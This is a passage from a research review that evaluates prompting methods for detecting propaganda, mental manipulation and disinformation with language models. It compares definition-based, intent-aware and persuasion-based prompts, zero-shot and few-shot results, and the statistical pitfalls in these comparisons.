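The self-check is also hard to assess. The prompt has no instruction to write out the reasoning before copying a phrase, so any checking has to happen before the answer begins. The conditions prompts produced more unusable answers than the definitions prompts, mostly because the model added explanations and summaries. The instruction to say which condition a phrase fails may have encouraged these additions.

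Another problem is that the team scored every version on the same 1,000 comments and describes no held-out set. If they revised the prompts after seeing results, they may have overfitted them to these comments. The main paper presents the conditions prompts as an attempt to fix the shortcomings of the definitions prompts, which would mean the team had probably already seen errors on these comments. But the companion paper says they wrote all four versions before sending any to the model, which would make overfitting much less likely.

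Overfitting probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in either case. A few handwritten sentences can't encode the answers for 5,300 phrases, and the drop in false slogans from about 1,200 to 250 is far too large to come from a few remembered errors. But a gain of a few points on one technique could easily disappear on new comments.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from Lithuanian. The researchers conclude that current models aren't good enough for this work in a language with few digital resources. They wrote the instructions in Lithuanian and kept the names and definitions of the techniques in English, but didn't test a translated set of comments or a fully English prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also did badly at finding propaganda phrases in English news, so the task itself may explain much of the low score.

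### The same prompts on other models

Finally, the team ran the conditions prompts once on each of four other models. The last column shows p-values after Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons (four here) because making several comparisons raises the chance of a false finding.

| Model | Mean F1 (95% interval) | Difference from GPT-4.1 | Corrected p-value |
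|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.485 (0.385 to 0.586) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.418 (0.306 to 0.529) | −0.068 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.351 (0.229 to 0.474) | −0.134 | 0.081 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.308 (0.213 to 0.402) | −0.178 | 0.0007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.235 (0.130 to 0.341) | −0.250 | 0.0001 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ significantly from GPT-4.1 after the correction. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 may still perform differently from GPT-4.1, since their differences were significant before the correction and the test has only 14 data points per model, one for each technique.

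GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be simply worse at reading comments than GPT-4.1, so the prompts may well suit the model the team developed them on. However, the team tried only the conditions prompts on the other models, so we can't tell whether the conditions helped GPT-5.4. They would have helped it almost as much as they helped GPT-4.1 if it had scored 0.25 with the definitions prompts, but hurt it if it had scored 0.45.

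Moving from definitions to conditions raised GPT-4.1's mean F1 by about 0.115. As a rough estimate, a model equally good at the task that gained nothing from the revision would score about 0.37, close to GPT-5.4's result. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored too far below that for the lack of a gain to fully explain its lower score.

Butkienė and colleagues conclude that their results generally transfer between models, because the same techniques tended to be easy or hard for all of them. But the techniques themselves could explain that pattern. Slogans, for example, would be hard to identify with any prompt that doesn't list the phrases in circulation.

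Experiments that tested each model with and without a prompt transferred from another model have had mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) automatically improved prompts for chess puzzles, then gave each model the prompts developed for the others. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made five of the seven other models worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average when models judged whether one statement follows from another. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts developed on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped GPT-4.1 and a Llama model too, but generally by less.

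Those prompts came from automatic searches, which can pick up a model's quirks more easily than a person writing rules can. Clearer written rules seem to transfer between models somewhat better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases raised agreement between human annotators from about 0.27 to 0.64. It also brought most of the recent models closer to the humans, but two small older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers used a Llama model to develop revisions to a codebook for political violence. On held-out texts, the revisions also improved Gemma-4-31B's scores, by up to 0.080 for riots, but some other effects were specific to one model.

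Detailed conditions could still hurt a stronger model if it applies them too literally. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found this on school mathematics problems, where a prompt full of constraints raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 97% but made a more advanced model worse. GPT-5.4 might have rejected any phrase that didn't "unambiguously" meet both conditions for doubt. If so, its precision should be high and its recall low. The study of Lithuanian comments gives only F1 for the other models, which doesn't show whether a model marks too little or too much.

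## Asking about intent or persuasion before the verdict

In most of the experiments so far, the model read one prompt and answered once. Some researchers instead split the task into several requests, so that the model writes an analysis and then reads it before giving a verdict. In intent-aware prompting, the model analyzes what each speaker in a dialogue wants. In persuasion-augmented chain of thought (PCoT), it identifies the persuasion strategies a text uses. Both methods beat simpler prompts in their original tests, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the questions about intent or persuasion and how much from the extra steps.

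### Three calls for one dialogue

Ma and colleagues designed intent-aware prompting for the film dialogues of MentalManip. They hoped that asking about intent would reveal the covert cases that their GPT-4 Turbo preview model missed with a plain prompt. The method has three steps:

1. The model reads the whole dialogue and summarises Person 1's intent in one sentence.
2. In a separate call, it reads the dialogue again and summarises Person 2's intent.
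3. It receives the dialogue with both summaries and answers yes or no to whether the dialogue contains mental manipulation.

None of the prompts defines manipulation or includes an example.

One of the paper's sample dialogues shows what information passes from one call to the next. George turns up unannounced to see his daughter Kristina, who tells him that he can't just appear, say he loves her and expect everything to be okay. When he asks her to call him Dad, she refuses and tells him to leave her alone. He apologises, promises to make things right and says he wants to be her dad again. The model summarises Kristina as angry because George has damaged their relationship and a declaration of love won't mend it, and George as wanting to reconnect and restore the relationship.

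The last call receives these two sentences along with the dialogue. The summary of George's aim probably makes a "no" more likely, because it describes that aim as affection and omits that he keeps pressing after Kristina tells him to stop. A summary that mentioned the pressure would make a "yes" more likely. Ma and colleagues don't give the model's verdict on this dialogue.

They checked the summaries for 50 manipulative dialogues, and 82% correctly identified the manipulator. The check included no harmless dialogues, so it doesn't show how often a summary makes an innocent remark sound calculating.

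### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The class sizes in this table are calculated from the published error counts.

| Prompt | Missed, of 605 manipulative | Wrongly flagged, of 271 harmless | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 187 | 96 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Three examples | 180 | 94 | 0.687 | 0.659 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 159 | 101 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Intent-aware | 130 | 110 | 0.726 | 0.685 |

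Intent-aware prompting caught 57 more manipulative dialogues than the zero-shot prompt and wrongly flagged 14 more harmless ones. Its accuracy was between three and four points above the constant baseline of 0.69.

Ma and colleagues consider the extra false alarms a minor drawback compared with the benefit of early detection. On this test set, the method caught four more manipulative dialogues for each additional false alarm. But if only 5% of dialogues were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, in 1,000 dialogues it would catch about 5 more manipulative ones and raise about 49 more false alarms.

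Some of the improvement may come simply from answering "yes" more often. A measure called d′ separates a detector's ability to tell two classes apart from its readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(recall) − z(share of harmless texts flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. By this measure, the zero-shot prompt scores about 0.87, chain of thought 0.96 and intent-aware prompting 1.03. The model separated the classes slightly better with intent-aware prompting, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.1.

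The comparison with chain of thought is also weaker than it looks. That prompt told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" and then to think step by step, so the model probably wrote no reasoning, whereas the intent-aware prompt gave it two written sentences to work from. Khanna and colleagues used a similar chain-of-thought baseline, whose list of steps ends with an instruction to answer only yes or no. Ma and colleagues didn't run a control to find out whether the question about intent matters. They could have asked for two neutral summaries of the dialogue instead, using the same three calls.

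### Intent-aware prompting on small models

Other researchers soon took up the idea. *CLAIM* (2025) describes a version for courtroom dialogues that infers the speakers' intents and passes them to specialised agents. One agent detects manipulation, and another identifies the main manipulator and the techniques used.

An independent test of the original intent-aware prompt gave mixed results. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it on three small open models in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, as part of the same experiments that showed GPT-5 Chat over-flagging film dialogues. They used MentalManip, the courtroom dataset LegalCon and their own ReaMent, which consists of dialogues from unscripted web videos. The table shows macro-F1 with a plain prompt and with the intent-aware one.

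| Model | MentalManip | ReaMent | LegalCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.603 → 0.458 | 0.475 → 0.326 | 0.481 → 0.385 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.534 → 0.619 | 0.539 → 0.637 | 0.515 → 0.562 |
| MiniCPM3 4B | 0.442 → 0.413 | 0.437 → 0.428 | 0.373 → 0.373 |

Phi-3.5 Mini improved on all three datasets, but for the opposite reason from GPT-4 Turbo. On MentalManip, its false alarms fell from about 150 to 86 while its misses rose from 25 to 110. Qwen2.5 3B already missed many cases, and its recall on the same dialogues dropped from 61.8% to 27.5%. MiniCPM3 flagged nearly everything with either prompt.

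If Gao and colleagues also applied their one-token output limit to the calls that summarise intent, each summary was at most one word long, and the test is weak evidence about the method. They didn't try the method on GPT-5 Chat. That model already missed very few manipulative film dialogues, so a method that mainly reduces misses would have little to improve.

### PCoT: persuasion first, then disinformation

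Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025), in *PCoT*, started from psychological research in which people who had learned about misleading arguments became better at telling fake news from real news. They gave models similar knowledge in two calls:

1. The model reads the text along with definitions of six persuasion strategies and the 23 techniques that belong to them. For each strategy, it answers yes or no and explains why.
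2. It receives the text and its own analysis, without the definitions, and says whether the text is disinformation.

The six strategies are attacking someone's reputation, justification (such as appeals to authority or fear), simplification, distraction, calls (such as slogans) and manipulative wording. On 536 news articles with known strategies, one prompt covering all six had a slightly higher F1 score (0.72) than six separate prompts (0.69).

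Modzelewski and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all 2024 models since surpassed by newer ones. They took 400 to 500 texts from each of five English datasets. Three datasets contain older news and social media posts, many about COVID-19, and two contain articles from 2024 onwards, which none of the models could have seen in training. About 35% of all the texts are disinformation.

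The baselines were three single-call prompts: a plain question, the same question with a request to reason step by step, and a longer prompt asking for contextual and logical reasoning. The team added the persuasion analysis to each. F1 rose in all 15 combinations of model and prompt, from 0.711 to 0.815 on average. A program that flagged every text would score about 0.52. F1 rose by nearly 13 points on articles and about 6 on social media posts, perhaps because a short post gives the model less to analyse.

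The team also fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller model, on roughly 40,000 texts from the older datasets. BERT scored 0.485 on the new articles, while the five models averaged 0.721 with the baseline prompts. Fine-tuning did well on the ten news and tweet datasets, where training and test texts came from the same collections, but it can fail on new sources.

### Percentages or points

The paper reports relative improvements of 12% on texts in which the model found at least one persuasion strategy and about 7% on the rest. The gains in points are smaller.

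| Texts | Baseline F1 | PCoT F1 | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one strategy found | 0.753 | 0.847 | 9.4 | 12% |
| No strategy found | 0.368 | 0.392 | 2.4 | 7% |

The 7% gain looks sizable only because the baseline is so low. It is also inconsistent, since Claude 3 Haiku's F1 on the texts without persuasion fell from 0.295 to 0.177.

About 13% of the texts without persuasion are disinformation, compared with about 41% of the texts with it, and that difference alone lowers F1 on the texts without persuasion. For example, a detector that catches 80% of disinformation and wrongly flags 10% of credible texts would score 0.82 on the texts with persuasion and 0.65 on those without. PCoT's score fell much further, so falsehoods in plain language must also be harder for it to detect. The financial texts with one altered number are an extreme case of such falsehoods.

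### How much the knowledge of persuasion adds

Modzelewski and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The score for the general definition is an average calculated from their results for the five models.

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline prompts | 0.711 |
| Persuasion analysis and verdict in one call | 0.765 |
| Two calls, with only a general definition of persuasion | 0.791 |
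| Two calls, with strategies but no explanations | 0.799 |
| Full PCoT | 0.815 |

Two calls with a general definition account for 8.0 points of the 10.4-point gain, and the detailed definitions of strategies and techniques add the other 2.4. A team could therefore get most of the benefit without the long list of definitions, which it would otherwise have to send with every text.

This still doesn't separate persuasion from extra computation, because even the simplest two-call version includes a question about persuasion. A comparison with chain-of-verification comes closer. In that method, a model drafts an answer, generates questions to check it and then revises it, without any special knowledge of persuasion. Across the models other than Claude 3 Haiku, it raised average F1 from 0.709 with the step-by-step prompt to 0.781, while PCoT reached 0.822. The gain from general checking was thus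 nearly two-thirds of the gain from PCoT. With Claude 3 Haiku, chain-of-verification lowered F1 from 0.588 to 0.441, while PCoT raised it to 0.774.

More reasoning by itself wasn't enough to match PCoT. OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini scored about 0.77 without PCoT, below Llama 3.1 8B with it (0.791). The team didn't report what would have been the fairest control, a two-call prompt with an equally long analysis of something unrelated to persuasion, such as the article's structure.

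### From persuasion to malicious intent

The PCoT team used a different first question in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026). The model first checked a text for five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. The next call gave the model this analysis, warned that the text might hide malicious intent, and asked for a verdict.

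Across five models, some of them newer, average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778 on English texts. On texts in six other languages, it rose from about 0.69 to 0.83, with the largest gain in Estonian. On social media posts, the method lowered the score in 5 of 15 combinations of model and prompt, though one drop was tiny.

Modzelewski and colleagues didn't run PCoT alongside the new method, but the two papers share two models and four of their five English datasets. GPT-4o mini gained about 7.5 points with each method. Llama 3.3 70B gained 10.9 points with PCoT but only 3.5 with the questions about intent.

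The questions about intent may also partly give away the answer. The definition of undermining public institutions includes "falsely exposing corruption", so the model has to judge whether an accusation is false before it can say whether the aim is present. An accurate report on corruption could damage trust in a government just as much. The warning could also make the model more suspicious whatever the analysis contains, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the analysis.

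### Credible texts persuade too

The main objection to PCoT is that persuasion and falsehood are different things. On average, the models found at least one strategy in 92% of disinformation but also in 72% of credible texts. With 35% disinformation overall, finding a strategy changes the probability only slightly:

p(disinformation | strategy found) = 0.35 × 0.92 / (0.35 × 0.92 + 0.65 × 0.72) ≈ 0.41

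Modzelewski and colleagues partly answer this by showing that some strategies are much more informative than others. The correlation between manipulative wording and disinformation was 0.47 to 0.63, depending on the model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For the strategies called "calls" and "justification", the correlations were near zero or slightly negative. This makes sense for justification, which includes citing an authority, as careful journalists often do. In PCoT, the model is given a separate answer and explanation for each strategy before it reaches a verdict, so it can in principle ignore the uninformative ones.

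Still, the models may rely too heavily on persuasion. GPT-4o mini's judgments of simplification had a correlation of 0.61 with the true labels but 0.72 with its final verdicts. Some of this difference is expected, because the same model made both judgments. The paper gives only F1 for the verdicts, so it doesn't show how many persuasive but accurate texts PCoT wrongly flagged.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested this risk more directly. They had GPT-4o mini play simulated US adults and rate how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The 240 false claims, written by GPT-4o, and the 40 true claims were all about events after the model's training data ended. Some prompts described common persuasion strategies and had the model name any it found before rating the claim. Others added a reminder that a persuasion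 strategy doesn't by itself make a claim false.

Without the reminder or the strategies, GPT-4o mini rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones. The gap grew to 1.00 with only the reminder, 1.61 with only the strategies and 2.06 with both. But once the model had the strategies, adding the reminder didn't improve how well it ranked true claims above false ones. The reminder mostly spread the ratings further apart, which would make little difference to a team that sets its own cut-off.

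Gemini 2.5 Flash had the problem described in the objection. On claims for which it reported no factual knowledge, the strategies alone cut the gap between its average ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44. Its rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones did not fall. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96. With that one sentence, knowledge of persuasion helped this model instead of hurting it, and a team using PCoT could easily add a similar sentence to the verdict call.

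These gains may be smaller for ordinary misinformation. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so part of the gain may have come from the strategies helping the models recognise machine-written text. Guo and colleagues also tested the strategies and the reminder in an experiment with 749 people. Those who received both didn't become significantly better on average at telling true claims from false ones, but they didn't become more suspicious of the true ones either.

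## What one-shot and two-shot results can and cannot show

Many tests of prompting use only one or two examples, and their scores are often low. The evidence mostly suggests that such a score results from one weak prompt rather than a limit on what prompting can do, although adding examples is often the wrong way to improve the prompt.

### Two examples for six degrees of truth

*Performance Comparison of Zero-Shot and Two-Shot Prompting in Detecting Fake News* (Roslan and Mohd, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, on two collections of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, called PolitiFact and Liar. Each collection uses six labels, from "true" to "pants-fire", and the model had to answer with one of them.

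The two-shot prompt used two examples, a claim that doctors and nurses who give the coronavirus vaccine can be tried as war criminals (pants-fire) and a claim about how much American billionaires gained during the pandemic (mostly-true). The researchers made 12,234 requests across four prompts, two for each dataset.

| Measure | PolitiFact, no examples | PolitiFact, two examples | Liar, no examples | Liar, two examples |
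|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.286 | 0.293 | 0.220 | 0.226 |
| Precision | 0.256 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| Recall | 0.222 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.218 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.149 | 0.232 | 0.126 | 0.199 |

Roslan and Mohd describe the gains as marginal, which is fair for accuracy. The accuracy gains are 0.7 and 0.6 points, and if each prompt ran on about 3,000 statements, each accuracy is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way. They also say in their abstract that the gains are not statistically significant, but they ran no significance test.

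But macro-F1 rose by more than half. Without examples, it was far below average precision and recall, which happens when a model overuses some labels and almost never assigns others. With two examples, the three figures were much closer together. The examples seem to have made the model use more of the six labels without making it much better at assigning the right one.

The examples may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also reworded and rearranged the instructions. The prompt also wasn't strong. It didn't define the labels, so the model had to infer the boundary between "half-true" and "mostly-true", and it gave no example for four of the six labels. Both examples were about the pandemic, but the Liar dataset dates from 2017, before the pandemic began.

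The prompt also left out who made each statement and when, although both datasets list the speaker. For the statement "I represent the fourth-poorest (congressional) district in the nation", the model began to output that the answer couldn't be determined without additional information, but the five-token limit cut it off. Adding more examples to the prompt would not have identified the speaker's district.

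### Why a weak score may understate prompting

A score belongs to one model with one prompt. What prompting can achieve is the best score over all the prompts a team could write:

best achievable score = maximum over prompts p of score(model, p) ≥ score(model, the prompt tested)

The inequality is true by definition, so only the size of the gap is in question. There is reason to expect a large gap when the prompt has only one or two examples, because with six labels, two examples leave at least four labels without any. Even eight examples drawn at random from six equally common labels would include all six only 11% of the time.

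Results with a small set of examples also depend heavily on which examples are drawn. When Maggini and colleagues repeatedly drew eight examples at random, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's F1 was as high as 0.10, depending on the dataset.

The instructions are often a first draft as well. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how much refining them can improve results. The starting prompt only listed the labels. The model classified 20 training texts at a time, identified which labels it was confusing, and rewrote the prompt with rules for telling them apart. The researchers then kept the version that did best on separate validation texts.

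On Ethos, a hate speech dataset, accuracy was about 68% with the bare prompt and 88.1% with the final rules. Under the most useful rule, a text counted as hate speech only if it both targeted people for their identity and dehumanised or threatened them, so swearing alone didn't count. A prompt with twenty random examples and no such rules reached 85.6%. Either result alone would have shown that the bare prompt's score was a poor measure of what the model could do.

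Rewriting doesn't always help, however. Choosing the best of five machine-written instructions gave only 63.4% on the same dataset. Across all eight datasets, the bare prompt averaged 80.3%, and both the refined rules and the 20 random examples averaged 85.6%. Two automatic search methods came within 0.2 points of that figure. On average, a decent prompt scored about five points higher than a careless one, and more elaborate work added almost nothing.

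GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with more help when the task was classifying rows of tables, such as predicting a person's income bracket. In *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) first had a stronger model write rules based on labelled rows and on GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes. With those rules and 16 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average F1 on nine datasets rose from 51.8 to 62.8 out of 100. The gain on PolitiFact could well be smaller, because a table row contains much of the information needed for the answer and a bare political statement doesn't.

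### Five models with zero to eight examples

Dwivedi and Soni's experiment with news topics shows that testing with only one number of examples can be misleading. The 200 articles covered world news, sports, business, and science and technology, so the results don't directly measure how well models detect manipulation. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
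| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Three of the five models scored lower with two examples than at their best, by 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, 0.06 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Scout and the 70B model did best with no examples, so their two-shot scores understated how well they could do with prompting because the prompt had too many examples.

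The changes for the two Llama 3 models are too large to be explained by which articles were tested. The 95% interval for the 70B model runs from 0.864 to 0.945 with no examples and from 0.574 to 0.694 with two examples. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini could be due to chance (p = 0.23 and 0.12). Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 reliably would take at least 700 articles.

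### The corrected scores

The 70B model's scores in that table come from a second scoring program. The first had failed to read many of its answers.

| Examples | Unreadable at first | Macro-F1 at first | Unreadable after correction | Macro-F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0% | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0% | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0% | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0% | 0.715 |
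| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 2% | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 2% | 0.781 |

With five examples, the correction raised macro-F1 by 0.53. Even after the correction, macro-F1 was lower with two examples than with none, by about half that amount. In this case, the examples made the model's answers wordier, or at least harder for the program to read.

Dwivedi and Soni say the first program missed labels inside longer sentences, but the code they print for it searches for a label anywhere in the answer. In the printed code, the second program can read only one kind of answer that the first can't: a different spelling of the science label, such as "Science & Technology".

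With five examples, such answers would have to make up 74% of the total. Only about a quarter of the articles were about science and technology, so at least 97 of the 200 answers would be wrong, and macro-F1 could not come close to 0.785. The printed programs therefore probably did not produce these scores. The raw answers would show whether the corrected scores are right.

### What could have caused the dip

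Dwivedi and Soni think that one to three examples distract the 70B model from a judgment it already makes well, and that five or more partly restore its short answers. They didn't test this explanation, and several features of the set-up could have produced the same curve.

The model may have favoured the topics that had an example, but that can't fully explain the lower scores. One example covers fewer topics than two, yet the one-shot score was higher than the two-shot score. Five or eight examples can cover all four topics, yet those scores were still about 0.12 below the zero-shot score.

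The order of the examples may have mattered too, since they were grouped by topic and the same topic may always have come last. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) found that small open models flagged far more harmless texts when the examples nearest the question were labelled "illicit".

Another possible cause is the limit of 20 tokens per answer. In the typical wordy answer that Dwivedi and Soni give, the model describes the article first and names the topic after roughly 22 tokens, so the limit would have cut off the label. The second program also takes the first topic name it finds, so an answer that began "This article about the world's largest software company" would count as "World" even if the model went on to name a different topic.

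The study also used only one set of examples. The published intervals come from resampling the articles, so they show how much the scores might change with other articles, not with other examples. Repeating the tests with the same numbers of examples, but with several shuffled sets and a longer limit, would separate most of these causes.

### When more examples stop helping

Scores often level off after a few examples, which weakens the argument that one-shot and two-shot results understate how much examples help. On the vaccine messages, dos Santos and colleagues saw little change beyond eight examples. Strong models may gain little even from the first few. In *TextReasoningBench*, four examples helped GPT-5.2 more than usual on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, but still raised its scores by just under 4%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative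 Idea Evaluation* (2026) gave GPT-5 three examples of a forecasting task, and the model's accuracy changed by less than a point at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

Adding examples sometimes lowers scores, which Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They gave seven models between zero and 160 examples and asked whether a software requirement was functional (what the program must do) or non-functional (for example, how fast or secure it must be). On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest Llama model got worse from the start.

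These declines may be due to the relevance of the examples as well as their number. The curves come from prompts that used the examples sharing the most distinctive words with the text to be judged. Each longer prompt therefore added less relevant examples, and the model had to find the useful ones among them.

Over-prompting is consistent with the inequality above. If a model's performance peaks at ten examples and is lower at 100, its two-shot score may still understate what it can do. But over-prompting rules out the advice to include as many examples as will fit in the prompt.

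### Prompts with dozens or hundreds of examples

Wu and colleagues studied a task closer to manipulation, the detection of posts and search results that promote illegal goods and services. They tried zero to 128 examples, with ten random draws for each count. Most models levelled off between 16 and 32 examples when separating illicit from harmless texts, but the models were still improving at 128 when they had to choose among 13 categories. The models were small and mostly from 2024 or earlier, so the exact counts may not apply to current ones, but the difference between two labels and 13 is consistent with the problem of coverage.

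The researchers also swapped the labels, so that "illicit" meant harmless and "harmless" meant illicit. With fewer than 16 examples, Mistral 7B did much worse after the swap because it relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. With 32 or more, it did about as well as it had with the original labels. One or two examples would therefore be very unlikely to teach a model an unusual definition of "manipulative".

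Adding examples also made the results steadier. When the researchers reordered the same examples on the two-label task, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. A two-point difference in F1 between two eight-shot prompts could come from the order of the examples alone.

With 200 examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.943, compared with 0.952 for the same model after fine-tuning on 4,480 texts. Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting needs 22 times fewer labelled examples. However, they picked the most similar examples for each new text, apparently from the same 4,480, so they still had to label all 4,480. Fine-tuning did worse with a small training set. After training on 280 texts, the model wrongly flagged at least 30% of harmless texts.

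An older paper, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024), tested up to about 2,000 examples on tasks that sorted questions and customer queries using six to 151 labels. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model by 36.8 points on average. On a task with 151 labels, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models of the time, levelled off fairly early as examples were added. Some of their gain came from giving fewer invalid labels.

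Bertsch and colleagues also found that grouping examples by label lowered one model's score by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples but did little harm in short prompts. Grouping is therefore a less likely cause of the 70B model's dip at two examples, but the large drop is a good reason to shuffle the examples in long prompts.

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) found that adding examples improved results in classification but showed no clear trend in reasoning. They also separated tasks where a model can rely on the most similar example from tasks where it has to understand all the examples together. Many models did much worse on the second kind once prompts reached 16,000 tokens. Working out a new definition of manipulation from examples is probably a task of the second kind.

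### Results from 2026 models

The choice of prompt still matters with better models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if a contract clause was a promise not to sue. With a standard few-shot prompt, the model got 83 of 154 cases right (53.9%) and answered "yes" to nearly all of them. Without the examples, it got 143 right (92.9%). Anyone who ran only the few-shot prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. The experiment covered a single task and didn't test whether a different set of examples would have worked.

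The opposite can happen when the categories are unfamiliar. *QCalEval* (2026) asked models to classify plots from experiments that calibrate quantum computers. Five examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 44.4 to 84.7, but all five Qwen3.5 models scored highest with one example and declined with more. These were images, so the result may not carry over to text, but it shows that a strong model can learn a great deal from a few examples when it doesn't know the labels. Examples will probably help less when a team uses "manipulative" in its ordinary sense.

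The wording of instructions still matters too. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) had models rank the sentences on a page and compared the rankings with what readers had highlighted. It used average precision, which measures how close to the top of the ranking the right sentences are. Asking for the sentences a typical reader would highlight, instead of the most important ones, lowered average precision by 0.041 (interval 0.028 to 0.059) for GPT-6 Astra and by 0.036 (0.019 to 0.058) for Claude Opus 5.5. The instruction that described the target more literally did worse, so a team can't judge wording by how sensible it looks.

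### Label errors and lucky prompts

Some weak scores have little to do with the prompt. Inconsistent human labels lower the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose three annotators each apply a definition correctly 85% of the time and the majority decides the label. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15), so a perfect detector would score about 94%.

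Cui and colleagues looked for labelling errors by collecting test items on which three prompting methods gave the same "wrong" answer in all five runs. They found 162, or 4.6% of the test data, and most were clear labelling mistakes. For manipulation, the highest achievable score could be much lower, since volunteers rejected 28 of 100 unanimous labels in the film dialogues.

A prompt can teach a model a strange labeling convention if the convention is consistent, so not every strange label lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach. In a dataset of questions that Cui and colleagues used, the correct label for "What is the first personal computer company?" is "human beings". This is hard to guess from the label's name, but the model used one misclassified question to write a rule that fixed more than 25 others. Rules and examples can't help in the same way where annotators disagreed with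 each other.

Scores can also be too high when a team tries many prompts on the test set and reports the best one, because the best score is partly luck. If 20 prompts all had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best score on 200 texts would be about six points too high, given a standard error of 3.2 points for each score. On 35 texts, it would be about 14 points too high. Real prompts tend to fail on the same texts, which makes the effect smaller. Still, Cui and colleagues found that DSPy, a popular prompt optimiser, overestimated accuracy by up to 14 points when it chose prompts on batches of 35.

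Tang and colleagues ran a similar risk by choosing the best number of examples for each model on the same requirements they used for their final comparison. Their best F1 was 0.95, one point above a fine-tuned model, and a lead that small could come from choosing the number of examples this way.

### What a fair test would need

The understatement argument is hard to test as it stands, because its defenders can always say that a better prompt exists. To test it, a team has to decide beforehand how much prompting effort is reasonable, and then measure how far the score rises above the two-shot result.

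Such a test would vary examples and instructions together. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, shows why. It tested three small open models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short sentences. These are the macro-F1 scores, in percent, for prompts with a definition of hate speech, eight random examples, both or neither.

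| Model | Neither | Definition only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.0 | 82.5 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.2 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 82.9 |

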